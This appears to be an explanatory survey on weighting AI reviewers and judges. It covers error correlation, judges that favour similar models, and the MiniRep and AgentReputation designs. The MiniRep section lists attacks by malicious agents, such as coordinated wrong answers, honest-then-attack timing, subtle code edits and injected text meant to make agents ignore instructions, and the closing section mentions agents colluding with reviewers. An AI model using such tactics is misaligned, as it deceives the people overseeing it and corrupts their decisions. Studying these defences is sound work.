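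If sound and faulty changes are equally common and the reviewers make mistakes independently, then by Bayes' theorem the best weight for a reviewer that is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A reviewer that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one at 80% gets 1.39, and one that guesses gets 0. If three reviewers at 90% approve a change and two at 80% reject it, the approvals outweigh the rejections by 6.59 to 2.77, and the change has a 98% chance of being sound.

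Now suppose the three approvals come from copies of one model that always agree. Together they count as one piece of evidence with a weight of 2.20, so the rejections should outweigh them, and the chance that the change is sound is 36%. All five trust scores are accurate in both cases, but each describes a single reviewer. The program also needs a measure of how often the reviewers make the same mistake.

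### How many witnesses a panel is worth

The correlation ρ between two reviewers' errors measures how much their mistakes coincide. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same changes. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 20% of changes. Both are wrong on 4% of changes if their errors are independent, and on 12% if ρ is 0.5.

The average of *n* equally reliable reviewers has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, where *v* is the variance for one reviewer. For *m* independent reviewers, the variance is *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

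*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten reviewers with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. A hundred count as 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than 1/ρ, or 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes, the vote was right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about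 0.02% in theory.

Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the majority isn't always mistaken. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online products. *RoPoLL* (2026) used 13 models to rate chatbot answers, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kind of task as Kohli.

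| Panel | Reviewers | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, three datasets | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, three datasets | 13 | 0.49–0.71 | 1.4–1.9 |
| Li and colleagues, three datasets | 32 | 0.43–0.49 (implied) | 2.0–2.2 |

Weighting the votes by past accuracy barely helps. When Kohli did this using the known correct answers, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Its members' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, so their weights could not differ much. On the other two datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When one model beats the panel, a trust score is more useful for finding that model than for weighting all nine.

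*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed each of its members.

### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

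Using reviewers from different companies helps, but by an uncertain amount. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

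A team that picks the reviewers with the highest trust scores may end up with several that make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth individually, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gains in accuracy are small, and since 32 models can form 201,376 panels of five, some panels will do well by luck.

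The coding team could measure these correlations by running all its reviewers on old changes whose faults it already knows. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, but the models tested were wrong about a third of the time, and reviewers that make fewer mistakes need a longer test.

### Reviewers that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort the scores one model gives another. If the model acting as judge makes the same mistake as the model it is scoring, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

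Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. They also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each one's accuracy. From the same answers, they measured how much more closely each model matched each judge than accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

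In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

This is a problem for trust models that discount each witness by a single amount. If the multiple-choice results are a fair guide, the Qwen judge overrated the related Qwen model by 30 percentage points and the Llama model by 16. TRAVOS would put both reports in the same bin and correct them equally. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers, which takes far more data than checking each judge once.

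Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They warn that overseers may rely more on AI reviewers just as those reviewers develop the same blind spots. Their evidence is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, and all the models are now old. Code reviewers could behave differently, though the 2026 measurements give no sign that the problem has disappeared.

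### MiniRep: reputation against malicious agents

Some voting agents may make accidental errors, and others may be malicious. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a voting rule for multi-agent debate that is designed to handle malicious agents. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, may discuss their answers, and then submit them to a rule that produces one result. MiniRep replaces only that rule.

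MiniRep starts by estimating the quality of each answer. The estimate combines the answer's support among the other agents with the output of a verifier, a small language model trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Another small model checks for signs of manipulation, such as text meant to make other agents ignore their instructions. MiniRep can flag up to three of ten answers as suspicious.

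It then multiplies each agent's weight from earlier tasks by

exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk).

With no sign of risk, an answer 0.2 below the median quality keeps 55% of its weight. A flagged answer gets a risk of at least 0.9 and a further hundredfold cut in weight, so a flagged answer of median quality keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight, a reduction too large for a good record to offset.

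MiniRep also limits the combined weight of *m* agents that run on the same model to 1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1) times the weight of the strongest one, so three such agents of equal weight count as 1.11 agents. In the effective-number formula, this corresponds to an error correlation of 0.85. MiniRep then selects seven of the ten agents, combines their weighted answers, and updates their records. Recent quality falls faster after a poor answer than it rises after a good one.

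Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: GoEmotions (labelling the emotions in short texts), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval Pro (Python programming). They used seven attacks:

- all malicious agents give the same random wrong answer;
- they search for the wrong answer most likely to affect the result;
- they support one wrong conclusion with different answers;
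- they answer honestly for 30 tasks and then attack on every task;
- they answer honestly for 30 tasks, after which only some of them attack at a time;
- an agent changes one arithmetic operation in an honest answer;
- an agent changes one boundary value in an honest answer.

Four mixes of strong and weak models and four choices of which agents were malicious brought the total to 112 attacked conditions per dataset. The seven baselines were equal voting, equal voting among seven randomly chosen agents, a running average of past quality, the Beta Reputation System, EigenTrust, TrueSkill (a rating system for online games) and Babylon, which combines past quality with the amount of activity. The table gives average scores in percent, first without an attack and then with one.

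| Rule | Emotions, exact match | Emotions, partial credit | MATH | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting | 18.50 → 10.71 | 36.42 → 27.89 | 59.25 → 43.75 | 79.50 → 51.75 |
| Random seven | 17.50 → 11.04 | 33.63 → 27.76 | 56.25 → 43.48 | 78.75 → 56.13 |
| Running average | 20.25 → 19.04 | 35.81 → 34.14 | 54.75 → 53.85 | 77.50 → 74.69 |
| Babylon | 20.50 → 18.05 | 35.64 → 33.72 | 54.25 → 52.54 | 77.00 → 72.20 |
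| EigenTrust | 17.75 → 12.42 | 35.32 → 28.53 | 56.00 → 42.01 | 76.50 → 77.92 |
| Beta | 21.50 → 19.59 | 35.89 → 34.87 | 55.25 → 54.37 | 76.75 → 73.87 |
| TrueSkill | 20.50 → 17.79 | 35.56 → 33.61 | 51.75 → 48.56 | 77.50 → 71.01 |
| MiniRep | 21.75 → 21.16 | 34.42 → 33.94 | 66.75 → 61.95 | 77.75 → 78.15 |

Without an attack, equal voting was the best baseline on three of the four measures, and it beat MiniRep on two of them. On MATH, the seven agents with the best Beta scores did no better than seven chosen at random. Reputation was worth using only when some agents were malicious. Equal voting then lost 15.5 points on MATH, while the Beta system lost 0.9.

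MiniRep's clearest success was on MATH under attack, where it scored 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for Beta, the best baseline. It beat every baseline in 84 of the 112 conditions, but these conditions are far from independent because they all reuse the same 100 problems. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, its lead disappeared. On other tasks under attack, MiniRep was slightly ahead on exact emotion labels, behind Beta on partial credit and almost level with EigenTrust on programming.

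### What the MiniRep results leave open

MiniRep also led by 7.5 points on MATH when no agent was malicious, so its advantage there can't come only from resisting attacks. A likely reason is that MiniRep uses the verifier's opinion before the vote, while the other reputation rules receive it only afterwards. The verifier gave low ratings to about 98% of the malicious MATH answers and about 45% of the other answers, some of which were wrong. Comparing MiniRep with a vote weighted only by the verifier's opinion would show how much the agents' records add. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems and acknowledge that they didn't isolate these effects.

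The EigenTrust result is weak evidence about the original algorithm, because these agents didn't rate one another. The researchers gave all of them the same opinions, taken from the verifier, so the scores settle after a single round.

All the rules worked from the same stored answers, with no debate rounds. The comparison was therefore fair, but it tested voting only among agents that never influenced one another.

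MiniRep also needs data on which agents share a model. Without it, three copies of one model could have three times the weight of one copy instead of 1.11 times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry could supply this information, but most ERC-8004 registrations were placeholders, and an attacker has a reason to lie. Shared mistakes could expose some hidden copies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

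### Does classical reputation transfer to debate?

Zhang and colleagues argue that marketplace reputation models don't carry over to debates between AI agents, for two reasons. A buyer can see whether a particular seller delivered the goods, but a debate produces only one combined answer, so nobody observes what each agent contributed. A false consensus can also look reasonable, so the answer alone doesn't show who was dishonest.

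The first reason is overstated. The system stores every agent's answer and can score each one separately if it later learns the correct answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Beta system received a separate quality estimate for each agent and resisted the attacks on MATH well. The system usually lacks the correct answer, and an overseer of a single agent can lack it too.

Scoring agents by how often they agree with the majority, rather than how often they are right, can reward the wrong agents. Suppose six copies of one model give the same answers and are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, while four independent agents are each right on 90%. The six copies always form the majority, so they get a perfect score. The better agents agree with them only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so they score lower and lose influence.

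A program that checks answers avoids this. If ten agents each write a function, the overseer can run all ten on the same tests and add a success or failure to each agent's record. But the tests have to be good. In the programming experiments, every voting rule gave so much weight to the examples in the task description that a program that failed all of them could not beat one that passed them all. The score for equal voting still fell from 79.50% to 51.75% under attack, so many malicious programs probably passed some of the examples but failed the hidden tests.

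Discussion makes it harder to credit each agent correctly, because an agent may change a correct answer after hearing a bad argument. The overseer can record answers before and after the discussion to see which agents changed their answers, but this doesn't show whose argument persuaded them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of debate, in which two AI debaters argue and separate judges decide. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With several human judges, weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even in larger panels. Discussion among similar AI judges could spread mistakes, because a judge in a correct minority gave up its answer more often than one in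 a mistaken minority corrected its own. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

### When no program can check the answer

AI reviewers can help most where checking is slow, such as in judging a research plan, but their reliability is also hardest to measure there. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they felt strongly about. On the resulting 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

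Fable 5 chose correctly in 55 of 92 cases, where guessing would score 50%. With a flat prior, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy is about 51%, so the test only just distinguishes it from guessing. Under the logarithmic rule, a reviewer with 77% accuracy should get about three times the weight of one with 60%. Thirteen independent reviewers with 60% accuracy would together reach 77%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of reviewers are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones, and a vote of three independent reviewers with 60% accuracy is right just 65% of the time.

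The test may underrate both the people and Fable 5. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that Fable 5 used very little computation and couldn't search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may prefer the worse proposal. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from reviewers' opinions. A trust score built on such labels estimates how well a model predicts expert opinion. Estimating how well it picks successful research would require carrying out some of the projects, including ones the experts rejected.

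### AgentReputation: separating strong and weak evidence

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace design that records how each outcome was checked. One layer handles the tasks, another calculates reputations, and a third stores the evidence, with proofs on a blockchain so that no operator can delete it without being noticed. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, and stronger checks count for more. The marketplace then applies a set of rules to the cards to assign tasks, grant access and decide how closely to check the work.

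In one invented example, agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. It has also done ten security audits, but only automated scanners have checked them. Agent β has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, and experts reviewed them. For an audit of a contract that handles $10 million, the system ignores the debugging record and favours β.

That choice seems reasonable, but it doesn't determine how much to rely on β. With a flat prior, the 95% lower bound on β's success rate is about 0.71, so the buyer may still need a second audit.

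The design also ranks types of check without measuring how much stronger one is than another. Suppose 80% of an agent's audits are sound, and neither a scanner nor an expert reviewer ever rejects sound work. If an audit passes a scanner that catches 30% of faulty audits, the probability that it is sound rises to 85%. If it instead passes an expert review that catches 90%, the probability rises to 98%. A trust model needs detection rates like these, not just a ranking, to combine the two kinds of evidence.

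Chishti and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown whether the cards predict performance or resist manipulation. They list as open problems how to measure the strength of checking, how to treat newcomers and how to protect private data. To stop agents and reviewers from colluding, they suggest assigning reviewers at random and having others check the work independently. Random assignment makes it harder to arrange a friendly reviewer, but if most available reviewers are AI models with the same blind spots, a second reviewer is likely to miss what the first one missed.
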